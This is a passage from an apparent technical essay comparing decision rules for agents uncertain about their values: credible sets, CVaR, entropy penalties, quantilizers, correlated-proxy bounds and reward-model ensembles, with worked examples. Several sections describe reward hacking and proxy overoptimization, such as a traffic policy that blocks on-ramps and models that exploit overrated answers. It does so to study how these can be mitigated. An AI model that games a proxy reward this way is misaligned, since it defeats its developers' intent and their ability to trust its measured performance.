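$$V(X)=\min\Big\{\min_{i\in C}x_i,\;\;k+\min_{i\notin C}x_i\Big\}$$

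so an excluded hypothesis counts as if all its scores were k points higher. With k = 200, Moderate keeps its score of 40 and Bold gets −800. With k = 100, Moderate gets 0 and the agent chooses Cautious. The agent disregards modest losses outside the set but still reacts to a catastrophe there.

The form of the penalty matters most for tiny probabilities. With relative entropy, the adversary incurs a penalty of θ ln(1/p) for making a hypothesis of probability p certain. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also discuss a quadratic penalty, which would be θ(1 − p)/(2p) for the same change. At θ = 100 and a probability of one in a million, the entropy penalty is 1,382 points and the quadratic penalty is about 50 million. Designers who like how relative entropy treats ordinary risks, but think it gives remote ones too much weight, could use a quadratic penalty instead.

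Adding a belt doesn't always change what the agent does. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) considers an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The set Q pairs the trial's statistical model with every possible prior, and the adversary can distort the model within a divergence budget. The paper shows that for decisions like this, and for estimating a quantity, the best procedure in large samples is the same whatever the size of the budget. This is because the adversary's distortions and the losses are both symmetric around the model, so the adversary can exploit any departure from the standard procedure. The result may not carry over to a case like Bold's, which lacks this symmetry because one hypothesis contains a huge loss and none contains a comparable gain.

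### Remote catastrophes

If losses have no limit, an agent with a soft rule can never dismiss a hypothesis just because it is improbable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion probability that Moderate loses a trillion points. That lowers Moderate's expected value by about 1,000 and its CVaR at 5% by about 20,000. The agent would give up all the benefits of Moderate because of a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, and anyone could influence the agent more by inventing a larger loss.

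The expected value has the same weakness, and CVaR at 5% makes it at most twenty times worse. The entropy penalty can fail where both of those rules work. Suppose an agent has an infinite list of hypotheses, where the k-th has probability 1/2ᵏ and an option loses 100 × k points if it is true. The option's expected loss is 200, and its average loss over the worst 5% is 625. But at θ = 100 the sum in the entropy formula has terms (e/2)ᵏ, which grow without bound, so the option scores minus infinity.

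A defender of soft rules can reply that scores should be bounded. If no two scores differ by more than B, a hypothesis with probability p can lower CVaR by at most pB/α. With B = 1,000 and a probability of one in a billion, that is 0.00002 points. The corresponding limit for the entropy penalty at θ = 100 is about 0.002 points. But a bound also makes the agent indifferent to differences beyond it. If designers cap all losses at 100, Bold and Moderate look equally bad under H5, although Bold's real loss is ten times as large. Bounds that are too tight can also remove the protection that steep losses give an averaging agent, as in the exchange between Demski and Armstrong.

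The hard rule has the opposite problem. A fourth option might score 41 under H1, H2 and H3 but lose a million points under H4 and H5. Its minimum over the 95% credible set is 41, one point above Moderate's, so the agent chooses it despite a 4% chance of losing a million points.

Widening the set to 99% coverage brings in H4 and excludes this option. But a long list of hypotheses will always have another one just below the cutoff, and each hypothesis that the designers admit can determine the choice by itself. The wider the set, the more often the agent will act like the one that gave up Moderate to gain a single point under H5.

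Both replies require designers to choose a number, but mistakes in that number have different effects. If the bound is 1,000 and the true loss under H5 is 2,000, Bold's CVaR is too high by 200 points. If the coverage is slightly too low, the agent ignores the loss entirely. Soft rules with bounded scores are therefore preferable when the probabilities are roughly right. A wide set is preferable when they may be wrong by factors of a thousand, since CVaR would then give the catastrophe a thousandth of the weight it should have, while a wide enough set would still include it.

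### Units and regret

All these comparisons take L as given, but its size depends on the assumption that the hypotheses share a scale. Dividing H5's scores by ten gives Bold −100, Moderate −10 and Cautious 1. Moderate's CVaR rises from 6 to 24 and Cautious's falls from 10 to 8.2, so the agent switches to Moderate. This change doesn't affect the choice under the credible set, because H5 is outside it, but rescaling a kept hypothesis can. If every score under H3 were five times larger, the lowest scores in the set would be 80 for Bold, 50 for Moderate and 10 for Cautious, and the agent would choose Bold.

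The entropy-penalized rule, which is not coherent, also depends on the unit that all the hypotheses share. Multiplying every score by ten while keeping θ at 100 gives the same ranking as lowering θ to 10, and Cautious then beats Moderate.

Designers can remove the zero points from the problem by measuring regret, which here means how far an option falls short of the best of the three under each hypothesis. Lower regret is better.

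| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | Largest in 95% set | Average over worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 1,010 | 20 | 254 |
| Moderate | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 40 | 54 |
| Cautious | 90 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

When options are compared by regret, the agent with the credible set chooses Bold instead of Moderate, and the CVaR agent chooses Moderate instead of Cautious. Cautious looks safe by its scores, which never fall below 10, but its regret reaches 90 under H1, which is probable enough for the adversary to treat as certain. Switching to regret doesn't change how the posterior average ranks the options, because subtracting the best score under each hypothesis lowers every option's average by the same amount.

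Regret does not fix the units, and it makes the choice depend on options the agent would never take. If a fourth option scored 200 under H3 and −1,000 under every other hypothesis, its largest regret in the credible set would be 1,100, so the agent would not choose it. But adding it would raise the other options' regrets under H3 to 180 for Bold, 160 for Moderate and 190 for Cautious, and the agent would switch from Bold back to Moderate. Brown and colleagues avoided this by comparing their agent with a demonstrator instead of the best option, and cited earlier findings that regret is the better objective when a good baseline is available.

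### Estimating a rare loss from samples

The calculations so far also assume that the agent can list every hypothesis. If it samples from the posterior instead, its estimate of CVaR depends on the worst few draws. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions for their machine-replacement problem and used a 1% tail, so each policy's CVaR depended on the worst 20.

In the running example, an agent with 100 draws and a 5% tail averages the worst five. Each draw of H5 replaces one of these on which Moderate scores about 40, lowering Moderate's estimate by 28 points. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no H5. If it contains none, the agent almost certainly chooses Moderate. Otherwise it usually chooses Cautious. The true gap between the two is 4 points, and the agent would need about 20,000 draws to reduce the standard error of Moderate's estimate to 2.

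A sample is even more likely to miss rarer hypotheses. A one-in-a-million hypothesis with a loss of a million points lowers the exact CVaR by about 20, but a sample of 2,000 misses it 99.8% of the time. An agent that applies a soft rule by sampling therefore still ignores most very improbable hypotheses, with a cutoff that depends on sample size and luck.

Errors can be larger with the entropy penalty, because one term may supply almost the whole sum. A typical sample without H5 scores Bold at about 74 and Moderate at 54, so the agent chooses Bold, even though its exact score is −540.

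Lagos, Espinoza and colleagues, in *Restricted Risk Measures and Robust Optimization*, look for ways to reduce such errors when value is linear in the unknown quantities. They stretch the set of average weights that the adversary can reach so that it extends further from the mean. In one example with five equally probable scenarios, the four worst get a weight of 27% each and the best gets −8%. The result is 1.4 times the average of the worst four minus 0.4 times the overall mean. Their computational experiments suggest that such sets can offset some of the error in estimating CVaR. But no adjustment to the weights can recover a loss that isn't in the sample. Designers who suspect a hypothesis like H5 can add it to the calculation directly, with its own probability, and sample only the rest.

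## What happens as optimization grows stronger

An agent that searches harder considers more options and can push each one further. For example, suppose an agent can take an action at any intensity t ≥ 0. The action scores t under hypotheses that together hold 99% of the posterior, and −t² under a single hypothesis that holds the other 1%. Raising the intensity from 1 to 100 increases the possible gain from 1 point to 100, and the possible loss from 1 point to 10,000.

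If the 95% credible set leaves out the improbable hypothesis, the lowest score in the set is t, so the agent pushes as far as it can. An agent that maximizes expected value weighs 0.99t against 0.01t² and stops at 49.5. Under CVaR at 5%, the tail contains all of the bad hypothesis and four percentage points of the rest:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}=\frac{0.04\,t-0.01\,t^2}{0.05}=0.8\,t-0.2\,t^2$$

This is highest at t = 2. If the credible set includes the bad hypothesis, the lowest score is −t², so the agent stays at 0.

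The CVaR agent stops at t = 2 only because the loss grows faster than the gain. If the loss is ct instead of t², CVaR is (0.04 − 0.01c)t/0.05, which is linear in t, so the agent refuses the action if c is more than 4 and increases t without limit if c is less than 4. For a bad hypothesis with a probability p below α, the threshold is (α − p)/p. The averaging agent refuses only if c is more than 99.

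Capping losses keeps very unlikely catastrophes from dominating a soft rule, but it also weakens this restraint. Suppose the loss is t², capped at 1,000. Once the loss reaches the cap, CVaR is 0.8t − 200, which exceeds the 0.8 points available at t = 2 when t is above 251. An agent limited to t = 250 stays at 2, while a slightly stronger one jumps to the highest intensity it can reach, so tests on the weaker agent would not reveal the jump.

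By contrast, an agent using the entropy penalty from the previous section with θ = 100 stops at t ≈ 11.6 when the loss is t². It also stops when the loss is ct, at t = 100 ln(99/c)/(1 + c) for any c below 99. Under this rule, gains elsewhere cannot make up for a large loss, but the agent also pushes without limit if the maximum loss is below about 450.

| Loss under the 1% hypothesis | Credible set without it | Expected value | Entropy penalty, θ = 100 | CVaR at 5% | Credible set with it |
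|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t² | No limit | 49.5 | 11.6 | 2 | 0 |
| t | No limit | No limit | 230 | No limit | 0 |
| 10t | No limit | No limit | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 100t | No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t², at most 1,000 | No limit | No limit | 11.6 | 2, or no limit if t can pass 251 | 0 |

If returns diminish, so that the action gains √t instead of t and loses t under the bad hypothesis, CVaR is highest at t = 4 and expected value at about t = 2,450. A credible set that excludes the bad hypothesis still sets no limit on t.

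A credible set limits optimization only if it contains a hypothesis under which optimizing further is bad. CVaR limits it only if the losses, weighted by their probability, eventually grow faster than the gains in the rest of the tail.

### Search finds the harms that a rule discounts

Considering more options can itself raise the risk of a large loss, even if the posterior and decision rule stay the same. Suppose the agent in the running example draws options at random. Ordinary options score between 0 and 100, and each scores the same under every hypothesis. One option in 10,000 scores 150 under H1 to H4 but −10,000 under H5. Its lowest score in the 95% credible set is 150, so the agent chooses it whenever the search finds it. An agent that looks at 100 options has a 1% chance of finding one. The chance is 63% with 10,000 options and almost 100% with 100,000. The probability of losing 10,000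 points therefore rises from about 0.0001 with 100 options to about 0.01 with 100,000.

Optimization tends to lead the agent to such options. Using resources for things that benefit people only under excluded hypotheses doesn't raise the lowest score in the set, so the options with the highest worst-case scores tend to devote no resources to those things. Neth's happiness-maximizing agent eliminated beauty for the same reason.

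Under CVaR at 5%, this option scores (0.04 × 150 − 0.01 × 10,000)/0.05 = −1,880, so the agent rejects it. But if the hypothesis under which it causes harm had a probability of one in 10,000, the option would score about 130, and the agent would choose it over any ordinary option.

If the posterior is right, that is a reasonable gamble. An option's expected value is never below its CVaR, and searching more options cannot lower the highest CVaR available. So the agent's expected value has a floor that never falls as the search gets stronger. The credible set provides no such floor, because it ignores the loss under H5, however large.

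CVaR is vulnerable to errors in the posterior, because a search for high CVaR favours options whose harms fall under hypotheses that were given too little probability. If the hypothesis with a probability of one in 10,000 should have had 5%, the option's expected value is about −358. Correcting the error would raise that probability 500-fold, but CVaR allows for a factor of only 20. Demski objected that an agent can calibrate its estimates only on options like those it has tried, so experience may not correct the error either.

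### Worst cases tied to familiar behaviour

The credible set and CVaR do not account for how unusual an option is. Other worst-case rules start from a reference policy, which is a policy or distribution of behaviour where the proxy is known to be fairly accurate, and allow the proxy's errors to be larger as the agent moves away from that policy.

The best-known agent of this kind is the quantilizer. It ranks actions by their proxy scores, keeps the top share q of the reference distribution, and picks at random from that share in the usual proportions. A 1% quantilizer based on human behaviour acts like a random draw from the best-scoring 1% of what people would do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the reference distribution. This is like CVaR's density cap, but it limits the agent instead of the adversary. If γ is the reference distribution, p is the agent's,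 and c is any cost that is never negative, then

$$E_p[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c]$$

So a 1% quantilizer can raise the average of any such cost at most a hundredfold, even if nobody has thought of that cost.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, credits Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy with showing that quantilizing is the best response to a particular worst case. The agent knows its proxy U, and all it believes about the true function V is that the two differ by at most ε on average under the reference distribution. The functions that satisfy this form an L1 ball around U, where L1 distance means the average absolute difference. The worst of them gives the agent

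$$\min_V E_p[V]=E_p[U]-\varepsilon\,\max_a\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

The agent's average error is the sum of γ(a) × (p(a)/γ(a)) × (U(a) − V(a)) over all actions. This can't exceed ε times the largest ratio p(a)/γ(a), and the adversary reaches that limit by putting all the error on the action with the largest ratio. The agent therefore wants a high average proxy score without a large ratio. For any given cap on the ratio, the greedy argument for CVaR works in reverse, so the agent fills the best-scoring actions up to the cap first, which makes it a quantilizer.

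The limit on average error, ε, determines the best share q of top-scoring actions to sample from. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 under the reference distribution, and ε is half a point. It is then best to sample from the top 10%. Their average proxy score is 95, and their average true score is guaranteed to be at least 95 − 0.5/0.1 = 90. If ε were a hundred times smaller, the best share would be 1%. If an agent instead always took the action with the highest proxy score, and that action had a reference probability of one in a million, its true score could be as low as 100 − 500,000. Even if true scores could not fall below 0, the adversary could bring that action down to 0 with an average error of only 0.0001 points.

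One objection to quantilizers is that they would not last. For an agent that maximizes expected value, a random choice is best only if every action it might pick is equally good, so a capable agent might rewrite itself to stop randomizing. Diffractor's answer is that against this worst case, randomizing is better than any fixed action. (The essay also proves that the agent can update its set of functions in a way that gives it no reason to replace the set.)

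The essay extends the result to other measures of error. If the agent knows a limit on the root-mean-square error, it should pick only actions whose proxy score is above some threshold, and favour each in proportion to how far its score exceeds that threshold. With a limit of half a point in the same example, it samples only from the top 4.2%. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any action the reference policy might take, the agent can take whichever of those actions has the highest proxy score. The agent can therefore optimize a proxy much more strongly when its errors are small and spread over many actions than when the same average error is concentrated in a few.

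Designers can apply the same inequality to a posterior over value functions. Suppose they test the posterior on ordinary behaviour whose true value they know, and find that it typically gives the true value a probability of 0.9. More exactly, suppose the average of −ln(probability) is 0.105. That is a cost that is never negative, so for an agent that selects the top share q, the average is at most 0.105/q. The typical probability that the posterior gives to the true value can then be as low as 0.9^(1/q), which is 0.35 at q = 10% and about one in 38,000 at q = 1%. (For continuous values, −ln of a density can be negative, so designers have to add a constant first, and the bound depends on it.)

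The agent then takes the worst case over every value function consistent with this bound, and chooses the distribution of behaviour for which that worst case is best. This is a hard set, but unlike a credible set, it admits more hypotheses as the agent selects more sharply. The solution is often a quantilizer, though it may leave out the highest-scoring policies if the posterior is very uncertain about them. The bound assumes that the posterior is as wrong as possible about whatever behaviour the agent chooses, so it will usually be too pessimistic. It also requires true values for a sample of ordinary behaviour, which designers may not have.

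### Rewards correlated with the proxy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures a proxy's accuracy by its correlation r with the true reward, over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. In a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives as people usually do. A policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The paper calls it reward hacking when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

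They prove a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let m be the new policy's average proxy reward. For each situation and action, let L be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy (its discounted share of time there) to the reference policy's. The χ² divergence is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. If the new policy goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, its average true reward is at least

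$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence between action probabilities instead. Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons to change this. First, small changes in action can add up. For example, giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time can eventually cause dangerous glucose levels. Second, as a situation becomes more overrepresented, the χ² penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty.

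They compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward, with the strength of each penalty chosen to maximize it.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
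| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimization made every policy worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on occupancy prevented this in all five environments. But the penalty's strength was chosen using the true reward, which would be impossible if that reward were unknown.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* turns the same assumption into a hard set of reward functions, all with the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. In the same units, the worst member gives the agent

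$$r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

The formula follows from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder. It does the most damage by making the remainder low wherever the new policy spends extra time, but it cannot use the part of the policy's change that follows the proxy. Removing that part subtracts m² from χ².

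Suppose the proxy scores half of ordinary behaviour one standard deviation above average and the other half one below, and r is 0.9. A policy that keeps to the better half in the usual proportions has m = 1 and χ² = 1. The adversary cannot reduce this policy's gain, so it is guaranteed 0.9 standard deviations of true reward. Now suppose a policy always does one thing from the better half, and that thing makes up 0.001 of ordinary behaviour. This policy also has m = 1, but its χ² is 999 and its guarantee falls to about −12.9. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.63 and −14.2 for the same two policies, so the explicit worst case is less pessimistic for both.

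This max-min method and ORPO had mixed results in the five environments. The table lists true rewards in each environment's own units and worst cases in standard deviations from the reference policy's average.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
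| Pandemic restrictions | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policy had the better worst case in all five environments, as expected, since it was trained for that. ORPO did better on true reward in three of them. ORPO's worst case was weak partly because the network that estimates L was poorly trained. When that network was trained longer, ORPO's worst case in the tomato environment improved to −1.09, better than the max-min policy's.

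The reference policy's worst-case score is exactly 0, because every reward function in the set has the same average under it. An exact solution to the max-min problem would therefore score at least 0. The trained policies in the table all have negative worst cases, so by the max-min criterion the agent would have done better keeping the reference policy.

The results also depended heavily on r. In the pandemic and glucose environments, training with any r from 0.1 to 0.6 gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, while values from 0.7 to 0.9 gave a higher one. In the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. The paper chooses r by the worst-case return and acknowledges that there is no principled way to set an unknown r. One suggestion is to measure the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour and calculate a confidence interval for r.

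Limiting the adversary to plausible rewards helped considerably. In a second version, every reward function in the set is a sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights that cannot be negative. In both environments where the paper tested this version, its policies had higher true rewards than the ordinary max-min policies, at −675 for traffic and −9.9 for the pandemic. Their worst cases over this set were 0.20 and 0.65, so they beat the reference policy under every reward function in it. When the evaluation used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from the proxy, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

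### Minimum or variance penalty in reward-model ensembles

Experiments with language models show how hard and soft rules behave as optimization increases. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same comparisons between answers. They used a larger model as a stand-in for the true reward. They then optimized a language model against the average of the five models' scores, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In the more realistic tests, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

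The experiments varied the optimization pressure in two ways, the first of which was best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. With mislabelled data, scoring by the average eventually led to worse answers as n grew. Scoring by the minimum or with the variance penalty showed no such decline up to n = 12,500, the highest value tested.

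The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

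Coste and his co-authors also tracked how much the reward models disagreed about the answers. With mislabelled data, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when they optimized the average score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes the same process in reasoning models, where a policy that maximizes the average score quickly finds responses that some, but not all, of the reward models overrate. This is the selection effect again, and both cautious rules counter it as long as at least one model gives the bad answer a low score.

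The experiment gives little reason to prefer either cautious rule, but their formulas differ in ways that matter more under strong optimization. If four of the five models score an answer 0 and the fifth scores it 10, the average is 2 and the variance is 16. With a multiplier of 0.5, which Coste and colleagues found worked best for best-of-n selection, the variance penalty lowers the answer's score to −6. An answer that all five models score 0 keeps its 0 and so ranks higher, even though no model scores it higher. Under the minimum rule, both answers get 0.

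*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules are versions of the entropy penalty, with the average and the minimum at the two extremes of θ. If the uncertainty about an answer's score is Gaussian, the entropy penalty is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. The paper suggests setting θ equal to the weight on the KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Halving that weight then lets the model move further away but doubles the penalty for uncertainty, so the model becomes more cautious as the optimization pressure increases.

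The Gaussian formula is unreliable for rare disasters, however. In the running example at θ = 100, it gives Moderate 51, close to the exact score of 50, but it gives Bold 7, when the exact score is about −540. Hahami and colleagues recommend the formula as a default because a typical ensemble has too few members to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They suggest CVaR as a more robust alternative when extreme errors are common.

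*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, from August 2026, puts a limit on what ensembles can do. Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them. The variance of their average error is then

$$v=\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

When the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones, and no number of models can match more than 2. If the averaged error has thin tails like those of a normal distribution, with variance proxy v, and no constant bias for the prompt, then the winner of a best-of-K selection is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this bound by about 41%, while going from five models to infinitely many lowers it by only about 9%.

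The paper also proves that disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the models share. If every model overrates flattery by two points, their scores are the same as if flattery really were worth two points more. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) relies less on disagreement. It penalizes responses unlike the model's typical ones, which makes it closer to methods based on a reference policy.

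These experiments are only indirect evidence about agents that have a posterior over values. Coste and colleagues' five reward models differed only in the random initialization of the part that produces the score and in the order of the training data. Their disagreement therefore reflects randomness in training and may have little to do with which value hypotheses the evidence leaves open. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and initialization affected results more than anything else tested, which is another reason not to treat an ensemble's spread as a posterior.

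As in the TrashBot test, the minimum over equally weighted models is also a CVaR, here at 20%, so these experiments cannot show whether a hard set performs differently from CVaR. The agent also takes the minimum separately for each answer, as the lava robot did for each step. This is more pessimistic than assuming that any one of the five models is right about every answer.

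## How each rule responds to new evidence

To update on evidence, an agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the agent in the running example receives a complaint that is five times as likely under H5 as under any other hypothesis. H5 rises from 1% to 0.05/1.04, or about 4.8%, and H4 falls to 2.9%. H1, H2 and H3 now total only 92.3%, so H5 is added to the 95% credible set because it is now more probable than H4. Moderate's lowest score in the set drops from 40 to −100, and the agent switches to Cautious.

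If the evidence is ten times less likely under H5 than under the other hypotheses, H5's probability falls to about 0.1%. H5 was already outside the credible set, so the agent using that set still chooses Moderate. Under CVaR at 5%, Moderate's score rises from 6 to 31, and the agent switches from Cautious to Moderate.

| Evidence | H5 afterwards | Posterior average | 95% credible set | CVaR at 5% |
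|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Bold | Moderate | Cautious |
| Five times likelier under H5 | 4.8% | Moderate | Cautious | Cautious |
| Ten times less likely under H5 | 0.1% | Bold | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ten times likelier under H1 | 0.16% | Bold | Bold | Moderate |

In the last row, H1 and H2 together hold 97.7%, so H3 leaves the set and Bold's minimum jumps from 20 to 80.

The credible set changes only when a hypothesis crosses the cutoff. Evidence that is five times as likely under H3 raises H3's probability from 11% to 38% without changing the set or any option's minimum. But if the complaint is 3.1 times as likely under H5 instead of 2.9 times, H5 replaces H4 in the set, and Moderate goes from 20 points ahead of Cautious to 110 points behind it. The same difference lowers Moderate's CVaR from about −44 to −49. The CVaR agent's choice also switches at a single point, but Moderate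 and Cautious both score 10 there, so an agent that slightly misjudges the evidence near that point loses little by its own measure.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

An agent that expects evidence can plan what to do in each case. It is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out the plan once the evidence arrives. *Conservative Updating* (2021) considers this condition together with consequentialism, which requires the choice to depend only on what is still possible. For an agent that always maximizes expected value, satisfying both conditions is equivalent to updating by Bayes' rule. The posterior average therefore never leads an agent to abandon its plan. The entropy penalty doesn't either if the agent applies it to final scores with chance included, because it then amounts to averaging transformed scores.

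CVaR and the credible set can both fail. The following example adapts one from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), where the uncertainty was about chance outcomes. An agent has three hypotheses, A, B and C, and will soon learn whether A is true. If A is true, the score is 2 whatever the agent does. If not, the agent must choose between Risky and Safe.

| | A | B | C | Set minimum, before | CVaR, before | Set minimum, after | CVaR, after |
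|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | | | |
| Risky | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| Safe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the evidence, the 95% credible set is {A, B}, so Risky has the higher minimum. Risky also has the higher 5% CVaR, (0.01 × (−2) + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0.4. If the agent then learns that A is false, the probability of B becomes 0.9 and that of C becomes 0.1. A new 95% set must include both B and C, and C now fills the whole 5% tail. Both rules switch to Safe, even though the agent foresaw this situation when it planned to choose Risky. Any agent that recomputes its credible set, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does at every step, can reverse its plans in this way.

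The agent could instead keep its original set and delete only what the evidence rules out. That would leave {B}, and the agent would stick with Risky. But it could never readmit an excluded hypothesis. In the running example, evidence a thousand times more likely under H5 would raise H5 to 91%, and the agent would still ignore H5.

Keeping the set fixed doesn't ensure consistency either. Suppose two hypotheses, J and K, are equally probable and both are in the set. A signal will be red with probability 0.9 under J and 0.1 under K, and blue otherwise. The agent can back either hypothesis, scoring 10 if it is true and −10 if the other is, or wait and score 0. The plan to back J on red and K on blue averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 under either hypothesis, so its worst-case average is 8. Once the signal is red, J has a probability of 0.9, but K is still in the set. Backing either one now has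 a worst case of −10, so the agent waits. It also waits after blue, so it scores 0 and gets no benefit from the signal.

### Committing to the first calculation

Economists have long known two responses to this kind of conflict. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) traces both to Strotz, who wrote in 1956 that people can either bind themselves to a plan or choose what is best now, taking into account that they will disobey the plan later.

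Under CVaR, an agent can keep to its original plan by tracking how much of the adversary's allowed reweighting has been used. If the agent instead recomputes CVaR at 5% after each observation, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20 again each time. In the A, B, C example, the adversary responds to Risky by putting no weight on A, which makes "A is false" ten times as probable as before. That leaves a factor of 2, so after learning that A is false, the agent should use a tail of 50%. Risky's CVaR at that level is (0.1 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = 0.4, the same as at the start, so the agent keeps to its plan.

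*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, builds a planning method on this idea for an agent that learns how its environment behaves as it acts. The method treats planning as a game between the agent and an adversary. After the agent acts, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by a factor of at most 1/y, where y is the current tail level. The agent then updates its beliefs and multiplies y by the factor the adversary applied to the outcome that occurred. The number of possible histories grows too quickly to list them all, so the algorithm samples them, concentrating on the promising ones.

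The test used a simulated car crossing a town with unknown traffic. Over 2,000 runs, an agent planning for a 3% tail averaged a return of 23.5 in its worst 3% of runs and 29.6 overall. An agent that maximized expected return averaged 5.6 in its worst 3% and 50.2 overall. A different method, which adjusted a policy in small steps to raise its CVaR directly, did about as well in the tail, at 23.9, but took far more computing time.

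However, choosing actions this way is not guaranteed to maximize CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give a counterexample to the claimed optimality of several methods, including this one. An agent has an even chance of receiving 10 or of having to choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. With a 50% tail, CVaR is 0 if the agent plans to take the sure 0 and −14 if it plans to gamble. The budget calculation gives 4, which no plan achieves. It is wrong because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has divided the budget, when the adversary should be responding to the agent's whole plan.

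In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) prove that the calculated value is never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also show that no single policy based on the current state and the remaining tail level can be best for every starting level. In their example, agents that start at tail levels of 25%, 50% and 75% reach the same state with the same remaining level of 50%, yet each needs a different action.

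The budget calculation is still correct for a plan fixed in advance, like Risky above. To choose a plan, an agent can use the target formula instead. The agent finds the best plan and target together at the outset, keeps the target, and then minimizes its expected shortfall. It has to record the rewards it has already collected, because the target applies to the total. The expected shortfall is an ordinary average, so Bayesian updating keeps it consistent. Risky's target is 1, and after A turns out to be false, the expected shortfall is 0.3 for Risky and 1 for Safe. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) describes the same equivalence for investors who commit to a plan. Hau and colleagues confirm that their objection does not affect methods of this kind.

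However, a committed agent may take more risk after bad news. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent crossing a grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earned 3, quitting on the left lost 2, and falling in lost 15. Moving right carried twice the risk of slipping downwards. With an 18% tail, the committed agent kept heading right even on the bottom row, where an agent starting there with the same tail would have quit. An agent that recomputed CVaR at each step set out to the right but turned back after slipping.

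### Planning around later caution

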